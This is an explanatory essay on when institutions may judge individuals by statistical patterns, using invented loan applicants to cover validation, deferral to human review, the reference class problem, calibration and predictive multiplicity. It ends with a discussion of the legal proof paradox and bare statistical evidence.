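# Judging individuals by statistical patterns, and when an AI system should defer to human review

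## How a system judges one person by what happened to others

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use statistical systems to predict what people will do or what will happen to them. These systems score each person using records of other people, such as borrowers who defaulted, patients who came back to hospital, or defendants who failed to appear for trial. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether an institution may treat someone this way even when the predictions are good. Predictions that are good for most people can also be poor for somebody unusual, so whoever runs the system needs a way to notice such cases and refer them to a human reviewer.

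Lending is a common example of judging one person by what happened to others, and the arithmetic is simple. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* puts industry adoption of classical machine learning, which includes most credit-scoring models, at 75%, compared with 71% for generative AI.

### From old loans to a refusal

Joan, an invented applicant, runs a one-woman roofing business and wants a loan to buy a house. The lender has files on 40,000 loans from earlier years. Its staff labelled a loan "bad" if the borrower fell at least 60 days behind on payments within three years, and "good" otherwise. Two thousand of the loans, or 5%, went bad. Lee and Lee (2025), in *A Behavioral Scorecard Model Using Survival Analysis*, used the same label on real American mortgages and found that 18,271 of 357,132 loans from 2018 went bad, or about 5.1%.

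Next the lender fits a model. That means choosing the formula which, given the borrowers' recorded features, comes closest to reproducing what happened to their loans. A common choice is logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get the log-odds of default (the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment). Suppose the fitted formula is:

log-odds of default = −3.4 + 0.04 × (debt-to-income ratio) − 0.01 × (credit score − 600)

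Debt payments take 45% of Joan's income, and her credit score is 640, so her log-odds of default are −3.4 + 1.8 − 0.4 = −2.0. Her chance of default is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + e²), or about 12%. The weights applied to Joan's two figures came from the 40,000 earlier borrowers.

Her credit score of 640 also depends partly on other people's records, because credit bureaus produce such scores by the same method on a larger scale. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes how the three US bureaus built one of them, the VantageScore, from about 15 million anonymous files. They looked at what the files contained in June 2003 and how the accounts had performed by June 2005.

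Lenders often turn the probability into points, and by a common convention 20 extra points double the odds of repayment. If this lender sets 500 points at odds of nine to one, Joan's odds of about 7.4 to one give her a score of 494. The lender refuses everyone below 500, meaning everyone whose predicted chance of default is above 10%. It set that limit because a bad loan costs it about nine times what a good loan earns, so at one default in ten the gains and losses cancel. Joan is six points short, so the lender sends her a letter of refusal. It would have approved the mortgage for an applicant with the same credit score and a debt-to-income ratio of 35, whose predicted risk would have been 8%.

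Real models have more terms. Lee and Lee use more than twenty. Their weight on the debt-to-income ratio is 0.0432, so ten extra points multiply the odds of default in any given month by about 1.5. They also include the national unemployment rate, so a borrower's predicted risk can rise even when nothing about the borrower has changed.

Unlike the weights, the threshold has to be chosen by someone, and the choice depends on what the lender means to do. Lee and Lee set a cutoff at a 0.78% chance of default within six months, and customers above it get a courtesy call. They found the cutoff with the Youden index, a rule that maximizes the gap between the share of future defaulters the lender would flag and the share of good borrowers it would flag by mistake. The calculation doesn't determine whether a flagged person should get a phone call or lose a loan.

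### The terms, applied to Joan

The lender observed that about 12% of borrowers with figures like these defaulted, and concluded that Joan has a 12% chance of defaulting. That is a *statistical generalization*: a conclusion about one person drawn from how often something is true of other people who share recorded features. (Joan belongs to many groups with different default rates, roofers for one, so picking the group is already a decision.)

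An *individualized judgment* would rest on facts about Joan's own conduct or circumstances. A loan officer might read her order book, ask why her debts are high and decide based on her answers. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer calls the ideal behind this individualized justice, which *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) describes as assessing people individually instead of by rules derived from similar past cases. People disagree about what counts as individual assessment. An officer who is reassured by a full order book assumes that roofers with full order books usually get paid, and that belief also comes from other people's cases. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) reports the objection that decisions which appear to consider the individual may in fact be generalizations. The objection has force, but an officer who asks Joan about her debts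 is still plainly different from a formula with two inputs.

The *validated population* of a system is the people, setting and period for which someone has measured its accuracy and found it adequate. Lenders commonly measure accuracy by testing a model on loans that were not used to fit it. Lee and Lee, for instance, fitted their model on 70% of the loans and tested it on the other 30%. Suppose Joan's lender did the same and found its formula's predictions accurate. Its files show that all but 60 of the 40,000 borrowers were salaried employees, though the formula gives no weight to how borrowers earn a living. The lender has therefore shown that its formula works for salaried people in its own region in those years, but it has shown almost nothing about people whose income arrives in lumps between April and October.

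A model's accuracy can depend on the period its data cover as well as the people they describe. In Lee and Lee's data, the share of bad loans fell from 5.1% for loans made in 2018 to 2.6% for loans made in 2021. When they tested their model on loans from July 2021, one month later than any loan used to fit it, it predicted too few defaults in 2022 and 2023, perhaps because the economy had changed. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen good borrower (0.5 for random guessing), was 0.82 on the loans used for fitting and 0.70 on the later ones.

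The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) lets lenders use an applicant's age as a predictive factor in a credit-scoring system only if the system meets certain conditions, including validation. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, the lender must validate and revalidate the system on its own data, even if it bought the system from someone else. The comment suggests checking, for example, whether recent applicants differ from those on whom the lender validated the system. The CFPB classes any system that fails the conditions as "judgmental", the same legal category as a loan officer's personal judgment.

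*Deferral* means that a system passes a case to a human or another procedure instead of deciding it. Instead of triggering the letter, Joan's application could have gone to a loan officer, or to a separate process that works from two years of tax returns. Credit bureaus do something similar when they decline to produce a score. In the Federal Reserve's sample of American credit records from 2003, about 20% of people had neither of the two scores studied, mostly because they had too few active accounts. Another 7% had only one, because the VantageScore had stricter rules about which records it could be used on. Whoever builds the system chooses which cases it defers. Deferral would only give Joan a different decision process, and the loan officer might refuse her too.

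### Two complaints Joan could make

Joan could object that the lender turned her down because of what other people did. She has not defaulted on anything, and the 12% describes strangers. She could also object that nobody has shown this formula works for people like her. The first objection is about *permission*, meaning whether the lender may decide this way at all. The second is about *validity*, meaning whether the predictions are accurate for the people the lender applies them to.

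The validity and permission complaints are easy to confuse, since an angry applicant will probably make both at once. Suppose the lender takes the validity complaint seriously. It obtains records of 5,000 self-employed borrowers, refits the formula, tests it on a fresh sample of them and finds that the predictions are accurate. Joan applies again and the new formula gives her 13%. She now has at most a weak validity complaint. Her permission complaint is as strong as before, because the lender is still refusing her over other people's defaults, even though those people now resemble her more closely.

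Even if a lender persuaded Joan that there is nothing wrong with judging borrowers by statistics, she could still object that these particular statistics don't describe people like her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* similarly distinguishes unfairness as inaccuracy from unfairness as judging someone by features of a group. In one of its examples, which concerns validity, a bank's records happen to include several borrowers named Jamila, all of whom defaulted, and the fitted model treats the name as a sign of risk. If the pattern is an accident of the sample, testing on fresh data should expose it, and the bank can drop the name from the model. Fresh data could not answer the permission complaint in the same way.

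People who have read none of this literature make both complaints. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked 19 people in a British city to think aloud about invented cases in which a computer had decided against someone on matters such as loans, promotions and car insurance. One participant worried about validity: "I don't know how many previous customers they're basing it on". Another thought it might be unfair to judge a man by comparing him statistically with other people, because "he isn't the same person". The reactions of 19 people to invented cases cannot show which complaint is justified, but they suggest that a lender who answers every objection with an accuracy figure will fail to address some people's concerns.

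The permission complaint is more radical than the validity complaint. If it holds in general, it rules out every scoring system, because, as *Fairness in Machine Learning* points out, such systems by design fail to treat people as individuals. To answer the validity complaint, the lender needs only evidence, which it can gather.

### Two ways of being an exception

Joan is an exception whom the lender could have spotted. Her file lists her as self-employed, almost nobody else's does, and a simple comparison with the old files would have shown this. The lender therefore has no good evidence that 12% is right or wrong for her, and she may be a typical risk.

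Paul applies on the same day. He is a salaried bookkeeper with a debt-to-income ratio of 45 and a credit score of 640, so he also gets 494 points and a refusal. Thousands of people in the lender's files look like him. But on the first of next month a signed legal settlement will pay off his car loan and credit cards, and the application form has no box for that. Without those debts, his ratio would be 25 and his predicted risk 6%, well within the limit.

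The American psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas, gave the standard example of this kind of exception. A man goes to the cinema so regularly that a formula puts the chance of his going tonight at 90%, but he has just broken his leg and is in a cast. Anyone who knows this will rightly discard the 90% estimate, even though the formula may be excellent. The formula has no input for broken legs, and adding one would hardly help, because too few of the recorded evenings involve a broken leg to estimate a weight for it.

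Meehl's example is persuasive because the cast is decisive, and few facts about a borrower are. Only experiments can show whether people can tell a decisive fact from a detail that merely feels important. Decisive facts can also count against the applicant, as when someone with 560 points has just heard that her employer is closing down.

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, list the technical causes of exceptions, and most of them match either Joan's case or Paul's. Two match Joan's. One is sampling bias, where one type of person is rare in the data. The other is distribution shift, where the people a system is used on differ from those in its training data, as when a British court uses a model built from American criminal records. Paul's case matches what they call partial observability, where the recorded features are not enough to tell two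 types of people apart, so the model treats both like the type it fits better. Their example is a computer science department that admits graduate students purely on undergraduate major and grades, and so misses qualified people who majored in something else and then worked in the field. Another cause, a model too simple for the pattern in the data, matches neither case neatly. If a lender fits a straight line to a curve, it can make a bad prediction about a person whose features are common and all on record.

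The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A computer can flag Joan by comparing her file with the old ones, but it can't flag Paul by analyzing his, because what makes him an exception isn't in it. A participant in the study by Binns and colleagues saw this difficulty when considering a man who had failed to repay: "he may have suddenly been made suddenly terminally ill". Somebody has to ask Paul, or he has to explain his situation to a person with the authority to consider it. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) similarly argues that individual decisions by judges are particularly valuable where highly relevant information isn't available to train the algorithm. It adds that people may also prefer human judgment on moral grounds, which recalls Joan's complaint about permission.

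### The choices, in order

Banks already have official advice on part of this. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which two other US bank regulators issued jointly with it in April, advises a bank to begin with a clear statement of what a model is for, then test it, generally validate it before first use, and keep monitoring it as clients and markets change. It is not binding, and it leaves out generative AI. It does warn that a sound model with accurate outputs can still be a high risk if the bank misapplies it, which is roughly what happened to Joan. But the guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so whether the bank may judge Joan by other people's loans never comes up. An organization that wants an answer for her, and for Paul, has a longer list of choices:

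1. Decide whether to use a generalization for this decision at all. A lender could accept one for setting a credit limit and reject it for calling in a mortgage.
2. Establish the people, setting and period for which the system is valid, by comparing its predictions with what happened.
3. Find a way to detect applicants outside that population before the refusal goes out.
4. Set the rule for deferral: which cases the system passes on, and to whom. Nothing in Paul's file would trigger a deferral, so the rule also needs a route for applicants who ask.
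5. Run the human review, with reviewers who can find out what the file leaves out and can change the result, and check whether their decisions turn out better than the score's.

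## What a score does and does not say about one person

Paul's 12% is the default rate among past borrowers with his debt-to-income ratio and credit score. The lender could have grouped the same files differently. Suppose 4% of the bookkeepers defaulted, and 7% of the borrowers from Paul's postcode. Paul belongs to all three groups, and all three figures are correct. If the lender's limit is 10%, he fails on the first figure and passes on the other two.

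A *reference class* is the group whose observed frequency someone uses as one person's probability. The *reference class problem* is the difficulty of choosing that group. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, locate it where a person belongs to two classes with different rates and neither class lies inside the other. (Courts run into it too, when a party offers bare statistical evidence, meaning nothing but the frequency of something in a group to which the person belongs.)

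Each feature the lender uses to narrow the class makes its members more like Paul but leaves fewer of them. Suppose the lender looks only at bookkeepers from Paul's postcode who had his debt ratio and credit score, and finds five, one of whom defaulted. The default rate in this group is 20%, but so small a sample is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 1% to 70%. The lender also can't work out the combined rate from the separate ones, because bookkeepers with heavy debts might default more or less often than both bookkeepers in general and people with heavy debts in general.

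The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, advised using the most specific class for which there are reliable data. That is often sensible, but Paul belongs to several such classes, for instance bookkeepers with his credit score and neighbours with his debt ratio. A fitted formula has the same problem. Roth and Tolbert point out that training a model amounts to finding groupings automatically. This lender's formula groups people by debt and credit score because somebody chose those two columns.

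### Other meanings of probability

Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this difficulty affects versions of all the main interpretations of probability, each in its own form, and not just the view that a probability is a frequency. He allows that some versions avoid it, but contends that those versions say too little about why probability should guide anyone's decisions.

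The classical interpretation of probability counts equally likely outcomes. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, notes that two coin tosses have three outcomes if only the number of heads matters and four if the order matters too. The chance of exactly one head is a third on the first list and a half on the second, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either list. On the logical interpretation, a probability measures how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, so it changes with the evidence used. A propensity is a tendency in the thing itself, like arsenic's tendency to kill. This seems to apply to an individual case, but Dawid finds little guidance on how to measure a propensity except by going back to frequencies.

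Subjectivists treat a probability as the odds at which a particular person would bet. On this view, a loan officer can give 9% for Paul without naming any reference class. But if someone asks her why 9%, she will probably cite one of the group rates, and to do that she has to choose a reference class.

### Dawid on individual risk

Dawid, a statistician, asks whether group frequencies can ever yield one person's risk. In one of his examples, Karl is about to sit a statistics exam. Karl fails 10% of his exams, and 40% of students fail statistics. An observer who knows of no relevant difference between this exam and Karl's others can reasonably put his risk of failing at 10%. If she instead knows of no relevant difference between Karl and the other students, she can reasonably put it at 40%. Statisticians call cases *exchangeable* when they see no reason to distinguish them. If the observer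 has both sets of records, she ought to combine them, but how to do that is far from obvious.

Dawid sees no good reason to expect the figure to stabilize as she learns more about Karl, and little chance of testing whether it would, because the group of people who match him shrinks to one. With complete information, every probability might become 0 or 1, as the probability of heads might if someone knew enough about how the thumb flicked the coin and how the air moved.

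Records of outcomes can't show what Paul's own risk was. A group's risk is the average of its members' individual risks (Imrey and Dawid, 2015, *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*), and many different sets of individual risks have the same average. Everyone in Paul's group may have had a 12% chance of defaulting, or 12 in every 100 may have been certain to default and the other 88 certain to pay. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) points out that a 50% chance of rain every day produces the same kind of record as a world in which God picked the rainy days at random before time began.

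A margin of error for one person doesn't help. Dawid criticizes the psychologist Stephen Hart and colleagues for trying to compute one. They illustrated their method with a card game that the player wins 75% of the time, giving a range of 74% to 76% for 10,000 deals, 66% to 82% for 100 deals, and 12% to 99% for a single deal. But the player either wins or loses a single deal, so the last range doesn't describe anything. The lender can put a margin of error around the default rate in Paul's group, but it applies only to the group.

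Dawid says of objective individual risks that "there are no such things!" He still thinks a forecaster can usefully give a figure for one prisoner or borrower, as a betting probability based on stated information. Others can then judge the forecaster by how the forecasts turn out across many cases. So "Paul's risk is 12%" should be followed by "given his debt ratio and credit score", and two lenders with different information could give different figures without either being wrong.

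In *Artificial intelligence and identity*, Bjerring and Busch (2024) call the subject of such statements the *statistical individual*. It consists of the features that place someone in a reference class, plus whatever the algorithm infers from membership. They contrast it with the person as he understands himself. A man with several overdue bills may see them as the way he learned to handle money, while a credit model lowers his score because of them.

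The features can also be things nobody would mention when describing himself. ASTA, a Danish tool once used to predict long-term unemployment, had about 50 inputs, including the longitude of a person's home and the average time of day of his meetings at the job centre. Bjerring and Busch show convincingly that a description built from such features differs from the one a person would give of himself. That doesn't make the person's own account the better predictor, since plenty of people who say they have learned their lesson haven't.

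### What calibration leaves open

If nobody can check Paul's 12% against his outcome alone, the lender has to check it against the outcomes of groups. The usual test is *calibration*, which requires that about 20% of people with a score of 20% turn out to have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.

In a group of 1,000 borrowers, 100 default. Model A gives every borrower a 10% risk of default, and it is calibrated because 10% of them default. Model B uses their debts to give 2% to the 500 with low debts and 18% to the 500 with high debts. Ten people in the first half default and 90 in the second, so Model B is calibrated too. Although both models are calibrated, a lender that refuses everyone above 15% would refuse nobody under Model A and 500 people under Model B.

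Calibration is a weak test in general. In a place where it rains every second day, a forecaster who always announces 50% is calibrated. Dawid observes that a forecaster who announces only 0% or 100% and is right every time is also calibrated.

The lender has a reason to prefer Model B, which has a lower *Brier score* (0.0836) than Model A (0.0900). This score is the average squared gap between the prediction and what happened, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0, so lower is better. The choice is harder when another model scores just as well as Model B.

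Model C ignores debts and looks at how long people have been in their jobs. It gives 2% to the 500 with long service and 18% to the 500 who are new. Suppose the defaults fall like this:

| | Long in the job | New in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Low debts | 5 of 250 | 5 of 250 |
| High debts | 5 of 250 | 85 of 250 |

Each model is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.0836. Yet Model B estimates an 18% risk for someone with high debts and a long-held job, while Model C estimates 2%. With a 15% limit, whether he gets a loan depends on which model the lender bought, and the two models give opposite decisions on 500 of the 1,000 borrowers. Researchers call it *predictive multiplicity* when equally accurate models disagree about individuals.

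### Using the disagreement to correct the models

Roth and Tolbert argue that the kind of arbitrariness in Paul's case is easier to deal with when lenders score millions of people. If two models disagree about 250 people, the lender can count how many of them defaulted and compare that with each model's predictions, a check that isn't possible when the models disagree about only one man.

Roth and colleagues turned this into a procedure. The lender finds everyone on whom the two models differ by more than some tolerance and splits them into two groups by which model gives the higher figure. If the disagreement is widespread, at least one of these groups must be fairly large. The lender then compares each model's average prediction for that group with the group's actual default rate. The two averages differ, so at least one is wrong. The lender shifts that model's predictions for the group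 by the size of the error, then looks for disagreements again.

In the example, Model B predicts an 18% chance of default for the 250 people with high debts and long-held jobs, while Model C predicts 2%. Five of the 250 defaulted, which is 2%, so the lender lowers Model B's figure for them to 2%. This reduces Model B's Brier score from 0.0836 to 0.0772, a drop equal to the group's share of all borrowers times the square of the correction (0.25 × 0.16²). In the next round, Model C is wrong about people with low debts and new jobs. After the lender corrects that figure, the models agree about everybody.

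The process must end, because every correction lowers a Brier score by at least a minimum amount and no Brier score can go below zero. Roth and colleagues trace multiplicity to the practice of choosing the best model within a fixed family, such as formulas with a single input. The first models in the example could not improve further because they were restricted to that family. The corrected models use both debts and time in the job, so they no longer belong to it.

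But the models now agree on an 18% default risk for people with high debts and new jobs, although 34% of those people defaulted. Roth and colleagues explicitly guarantee that the models will agree, not that they will be right. The corrections always reduce error, but they stop once the two models no longer disagree.

Roth and Tolbert estimate how much data this takes when the starting Brier scores are at most 0.1 and the goal is predictions within five percentage points of each other for 95% of people. Leaving out constant factors, they get about 800 rounds and 34,000 records. Joan's lender has 40,000 files, so the requirement isn't unreasonable. But five points is a wide tolerance for a lender with a 5% default rate. Predictions of 8% and 12% would count as agreement, even though this lender approves people at 8% and refuses them at 12%.

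The same caution applies to the experiments. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the procedure 4,517 times on five standard datasets, including German credit records and data on criminal defendants. They picked pairs of models with similar accuracy whose predictions differed by more than 20 points for at least 5% of people. Every run finished within seven rounds, although the theory allowed for hundreds or thousands. Accuracy improved, and in nearly all cases no disagreement remained. But only gaps of more than 20 points counted as disagreements, so models B and C, which are 16 points apart on half the borrowers, would have passed without correction.

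Behzad and colleagues also merged whole collections of models by reconciling them two at a time. The order affected the result, so some arbitrariness remains in the choice of which pair to start with. On one dataset, the final squared error was 0.155 in one order and 0.146 in another.

Another theorem concerns minorities. If one model is accurate for a group and the other isn't, the reconciled models will be nearly as accurate for that group as the better one was, provided the group's share of the population is at least √(4ε + 3α). Here ε is the tolerance and α is the share of people who may remain in dispute. In the experiments these were 0.2 and 0.05, which makes the minimum share 97%, so the guarantee covers no minority at those settings. To cover a group that makes up 10% of borrowers, a lender would have to set both numbers at around 0.0014.

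### Calibration within many groups

Reconciliation finds the groups to check from where two models disagree. A lender can also list groups in advance. A model is *multicalibrated* for a list of reference classes if its average prediction in every class matches the average outcome to within a small tolerance. If the list also includes classes defined by the model's own output, such as bookkeepers with a score of 12%, the model must also be calibrated inside each group.

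Model B fails this test because it predicts an average default risk of 10% for people new in their jobs, but 18% of them default. A lender that had put job tenure on its list would have caught the error without seeing Model C.

Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018. Roth and Tolbert report the main result of that work, which is that a lender with enough data can correct an existing model until it is calibrated for every class on any given list, and that the corrections only improve its Brier score. This partly answers Paul's original problem, because one model can be right on average about bookkeepers, his neighbours and people with his debts, so the lender needn't choose between them.

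Adding more classes to the list takes little extra data, since the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, but including a rare class can take much more. If seven of the 60 non-salaried borrowers in the lender's files had defaulted, the true default rate for such people could plausibly be anything from 5% to 23%, and it would be as hard to fault a model that predicted 8% as one that predicted 18%.

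Multicalibrated models can still disagree about individuals. Only a model calibrated for every possible class, including classes of one person, would have to give each person's true probability, and checking that would take many observations of every kind of person. Dawid reports a related theorem about forecasters who use the same information and pass every test that could be built from it. Their forecasts must converge, but only over an infinite sequence of cases, so either forecaster could change the probabilities for Joan, Paul and any finite number of other people and still pass.

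### Ranges instead of probabilities

*Conformal prediction* reports a range instead of a single figure, with a guarantee about how often such ranges contain the true value. Suppose a lender wants to predict applicants' incomes for next year. It fits any kind of model to some of its files, then tests the model on 999 others and records how far off each prediction was. If the 900th smallest error is $6,000, every new applicant gets a range of $6,000 either side of the model's prediction.

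The argument for this is short. If a new applicant is exchangeable with those 999 people, her error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. Nothing in the argument depends on the model being good or on how incomes are distributed. (A bad model just produces wide ranges.)

The 90% is an average over applicants. If nine applicants in ten are salaried and the ranges are right for 95% of them, the average is still 90% when the ranges are right for only 45% of the rest. A roofer with seasonal earnings who heard "90%" would be misled about how reliable her own range is. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, stress that many practical uses require predictions that are valid for a given individual, and that the standard method doesn't provide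 this.

No method can provide a useful guarantee for every person without assumptions about the population. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), Vladimir Vovk and colleagues showed in 2005 that where features vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee must give trivial answers. Roughly, nobody in the files has exactly Joan's features, so we can't use the files to rule out that people with exactly her features are quite unlike their nearest neighbours. To allow for that possibility, a method must give her a range wide enough to include almost anything. For a loan, this means predicting only that she will either repay or default.

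Barber and colleagues looked for weaker guarantees that might still be useful to individuals and found that some of these are also hard to achieve. Later work proved similar limits for estimating the average outcome among people who share an exact set of features. A default probability is such an average, with defaults counted as 1 and repayments as 0. The lender can still run the procedure separately for self-employed applicants if it has enough of their files, and the 90% guarantee will then hold for them as a group.

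### What a lender could promise Paul

From its records alone, a lender can prove things only about groups, such as calibration across a score band, multicalibration across the classes on a list, or ranges that hold for 90% of applicants. Even these guarantees hold only if future applicants resemble past ones. A statistical guarantee about Paul himself also requires that nothing anyone knows about him sets him apart from other people with his figures. If that were true, 12% would be a reasonable probability to use for him, but it is false because a settlement is about to pay off his debts.

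Roth and colleagues consider a related complaint from someone they call Kasey. Two models agree about 99% of people but disagree about him, so their general agreement doesn't reassure him. Roth and colleagues concede that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. But they argue that few people are in his position, so the institution can send such cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours him. A lender could promise this to an individual applicant, because it can run both models on his file and see whether they agree. How large a gap should trigger deferral depends on what errors and reviews cost. The proposal also assumes that the lender's data represent its applicants. If self-employed people are scarce in the files but common among the applicants, the models could disagree about many more people than expected.

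Two models that both lack a field for Paul's settlement can agree perfectly about him, so their agreement would not help him. Roth and colleagues answer the objection that a model omits a crucial fact about a person by proposing to add the fact to the data. Their guarantee holds however much the lender records, but Paul's settlement, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, may be too rare for a model to learn from.

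Dawid suggests that a statute could fix which characteristics a risk assessment considers, making its forecasts somewhat less precise about individuals but testable. He adds that a person might then appeal on the ground that the assessment had left out something relevant to his case, but would have to show this himself. In Paul's case, he could begin by citing the signed settlement.

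## Whether group statistics can count as evidence about an individual

Paul's lender can be sure that 12% of past borrowers with his figures defaulted and still wonder whether that is evidence about Paul. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about a more extreme version of this question, in which a court has nothing against a defendant except a very high frequency. They call it the *proof paradox* because bare statistical evidence can make a claim more probable than the law seems to require, yet most people still think a court shouldn't rule on that evidence alone.

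### The gatecrashers, the bus and the prison yard

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the best-known civil example in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organizers issued no tickets, so no spectator can prove that he paid. They sue one spectator, and the chance that he gatecrashed is 50.1%. A civil claimant usually has to show only that a claim is more probable than not, so the organizers should win. They could then sue the other 999 on the same evidence and collect a second time from everyone who had paid.

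In the blue bus case, an unidentified bus injures a pedestrian on a route where one company runs most of the buses. Ross's *Recent work on the proof paradox* uses a version in which the company runs 75% of them. The law professor Charles Nesson supplied a criminal case, in which 24 of the 25 prisoners in an exercise yard attack a guard and one refuses to join in. Nobody can tell which one refused, so whichever prisoner the state prosecutes, the chance that he is guilty is 96%.

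That looks like enough for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Lawyers commonly put that standard at 90% to 95%, according to Gardiner's *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence*. In a survey cited in Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), over two thirds of the judges put it at 95% or lower.

Courts rely on witnesses who are less reliable than some group statistics. Bolinger's *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence* compares two prison yards. In one, 95 of 100 prisoners attack a guard, and the state prosecutes Alex because he was there. In the other, a single prisoner attacks, and a witness who is right 85% of the time in such conditions names Alex. Conviction seems acceptable only in the second yard. But convicting 100 people on such testimony would punish about 15 innocent prisoners, compared with about five if the convictions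 relied on the 95% frequency.

### What mock jurors do

The psychologist Gary Wells tested this reaction on mock jurors in 1992. In the mock case, a woman saw a bus kill her dog but couldn't tell whose bus it was. One group of jurors learned that the Blue Bus Company accounted for 80% of the traffic on the road and the Gray Bus Company for the rest. Another group learned that an attendant had logged a Blue bus on the road around the time of the accident, and that 20% of the log's entries were wrong. Both groups put the chance that a Blue bus was responsible at about 80%. But only 8.2% of the jurors with the traffic figures found the company liable, compared with 67.1% of those with the attendant's log.

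Wells also tested tyre-track evidence. Jurors tended not to find against the Blue company when an official testified that tracks at the scene matched 80% of its buses and 20% of the Gray company's. They tended to find against it when he testified that he believed a particular Blue bus was responsible, based on a matching technique that was right 80% of the time. To explain this, Wells suggested that jurors consider whether the truth of the evidence depends on what happened in the accident. If a Gray bus was responsible, the official's belief is false, but the 80% and 20% figures are still correct.

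Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, replicated the effect but proposed a different cause. They suggested that jurors rule for the company when they can easily imagine that the other company's bus was responsible. In one condition, the official admitted under cross-examination that it could have been a Gray bus. Jurors gave the same probability as before, but fewer of them found against the company. In 2012 Hal Arkes and colleagues found that jurors who ruled for the company tended to agree that it is unfair to blame a company for something it only probably did.

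So verdicts depend on something besides the estimated probability. It is harder to say whether they should, and philosophers have proposed several tests for distinguishing individualized evidence from bare statistics.

### Causes and counterfactuals

Thomson's test is causal. In her example, a cab weaves across the road at night and forces Mrs. Smith into a parked car. She couldn't see the cab's colour, but Red Cab ran six in ten of the cabs in town. Thomson suspects that people find this case lacks evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the fact in dispute. The accident could have caused the evidence, as when a witness says the cab looked red because it was red. The evidence could be something that helped cause the accident, such as a drunken party Red Cab gave its drivers that evening. Or the accident and the evidence could share a cause, as when a red cab with a drunk driver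 hits another car four blocks farther on. Red Cab's share of the market has none of these connections to the accident.

Thomson accepts some statistics as individualized evidence. Suppose a rejected job applicant shows that the racial make-up of an employer's workforce differs widely from that of the local population. Thomson counts these figures as individualized because an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection. This seems right, and a rule against all statistics would exclude such evidence.

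The most awkward case for Thomson's test comes from the philosopher Michael Blome-Tillmann, and Gardiner retells it. A venue sells 10 seats and 80 people turn up. Oppy, walking past, sees the crowd slipping in and joins them. The high proportion of gatecrashers helped cause his gatecrashing, so on a literal reading of Thomson's test it is individualized evidence against him. But the venue has no evidence against Oppy that it doesn't also have against the ten who paid. Thomson's defenders could reply that the venue would first have to show that Oppy noticed the crowd, and that this would be evidence about him.

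The causal account of individualized evidence is harder to defend when the defendant is innocent. If the cab was green, its being red can't have caused a witness to report a red cab, so the mistaken testimony isn't individualized evidence. A court would need to know who was responsible before it could tell whether the testimony was individualized.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a counterfactual test in 2012. They call evidence *sensitive* if, had the claim been false, the court would not have had that evidence. If a green cab had forced Mrs. Smith off the road, Red Cab would still have run six in ten of the cabs, so the statistic would have been the same, whereas a good witness would have reported a green cab. They also argued that sensitivity matters in practice because punishment deters people only if they can avoid it by obeying the law. The threat of punishment gives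 a prisoner no reason to stand aside if he expects the court to convict him on the 96% figure anyway.

Ross points out that false verdicts are a problem here too. Several convincing witnesses may all be mistaken, and a court that believes them has arguably done nothing wrong. But it had the testimony even though the claim was false, so the testimony wasn't sensitive. Enoch and colleagues answer that evidence need only be sensitive in the cases where the claim is true. (Other philosophers require *safety*, meaning that the verdict could not easily have been wrong. On the usual definition no false verdict is safe either.)

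Wells's tyre-track case suggests that jurors' willingness to rely on evidence doesn't depend on its sensitivity, even if sensitivity is a good rule. The tracks would probably have been different if a Gray bus had killed the dog, but jurors were still reluctant to rely on them.

### What would need explaining

Martin Smith's 2018 test works the same way for true and false accusations. Evidence gives *normic support* to a claim if having the evidence while the claim is false would require more explanation than having it while the claim is true. Suppose a video shows a prisoner hitting the guard, but he didn't do it. There must be an explanation, perhaps that someone tampered with the recording. If the evidence is only that 24 of the 25 prisoners joined the attack, his being the one who refused needs no such explanation, because one of them had to be.

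Blome-Tillmann objects that bare statistics sometimes pass this test. In his example, only 300 of the 1,000 spectators at a bullfight paid, and activists in the arena claim responsibility for the gatecrashing. Luis, a 22-year-old political science student, was there. Among people aged 20 to 25, 86% disapprove of bullfighting, as do 83% of people with a background in the social sciences or humanities. Luis's presence is easy to explain if he came in with the protesters, but puzzling if he paid. The statistics seem to give normic support, but it would still be wrong to find against him.

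One reply is that an explanation can be harder to find even when there is no more to explain. Luis may enjoy bullfights, or someone he fancies may have invited him. Silva, in *Legal Standards of Proof*, credits this reply to a referee and then constructs a case that avoids it, in which Luis belongs to a family that has protested at almost every bullfight for 15 years. Guards recognise the family and turn them away, and they then nearly always gatecrash. Photographs show Luis inside. If he paid, we need an explanation of how he got past the guards and the cashiers. But Luis has no record of protest, and Silva thinks a court shouldn't hold him liable because of his relatives.

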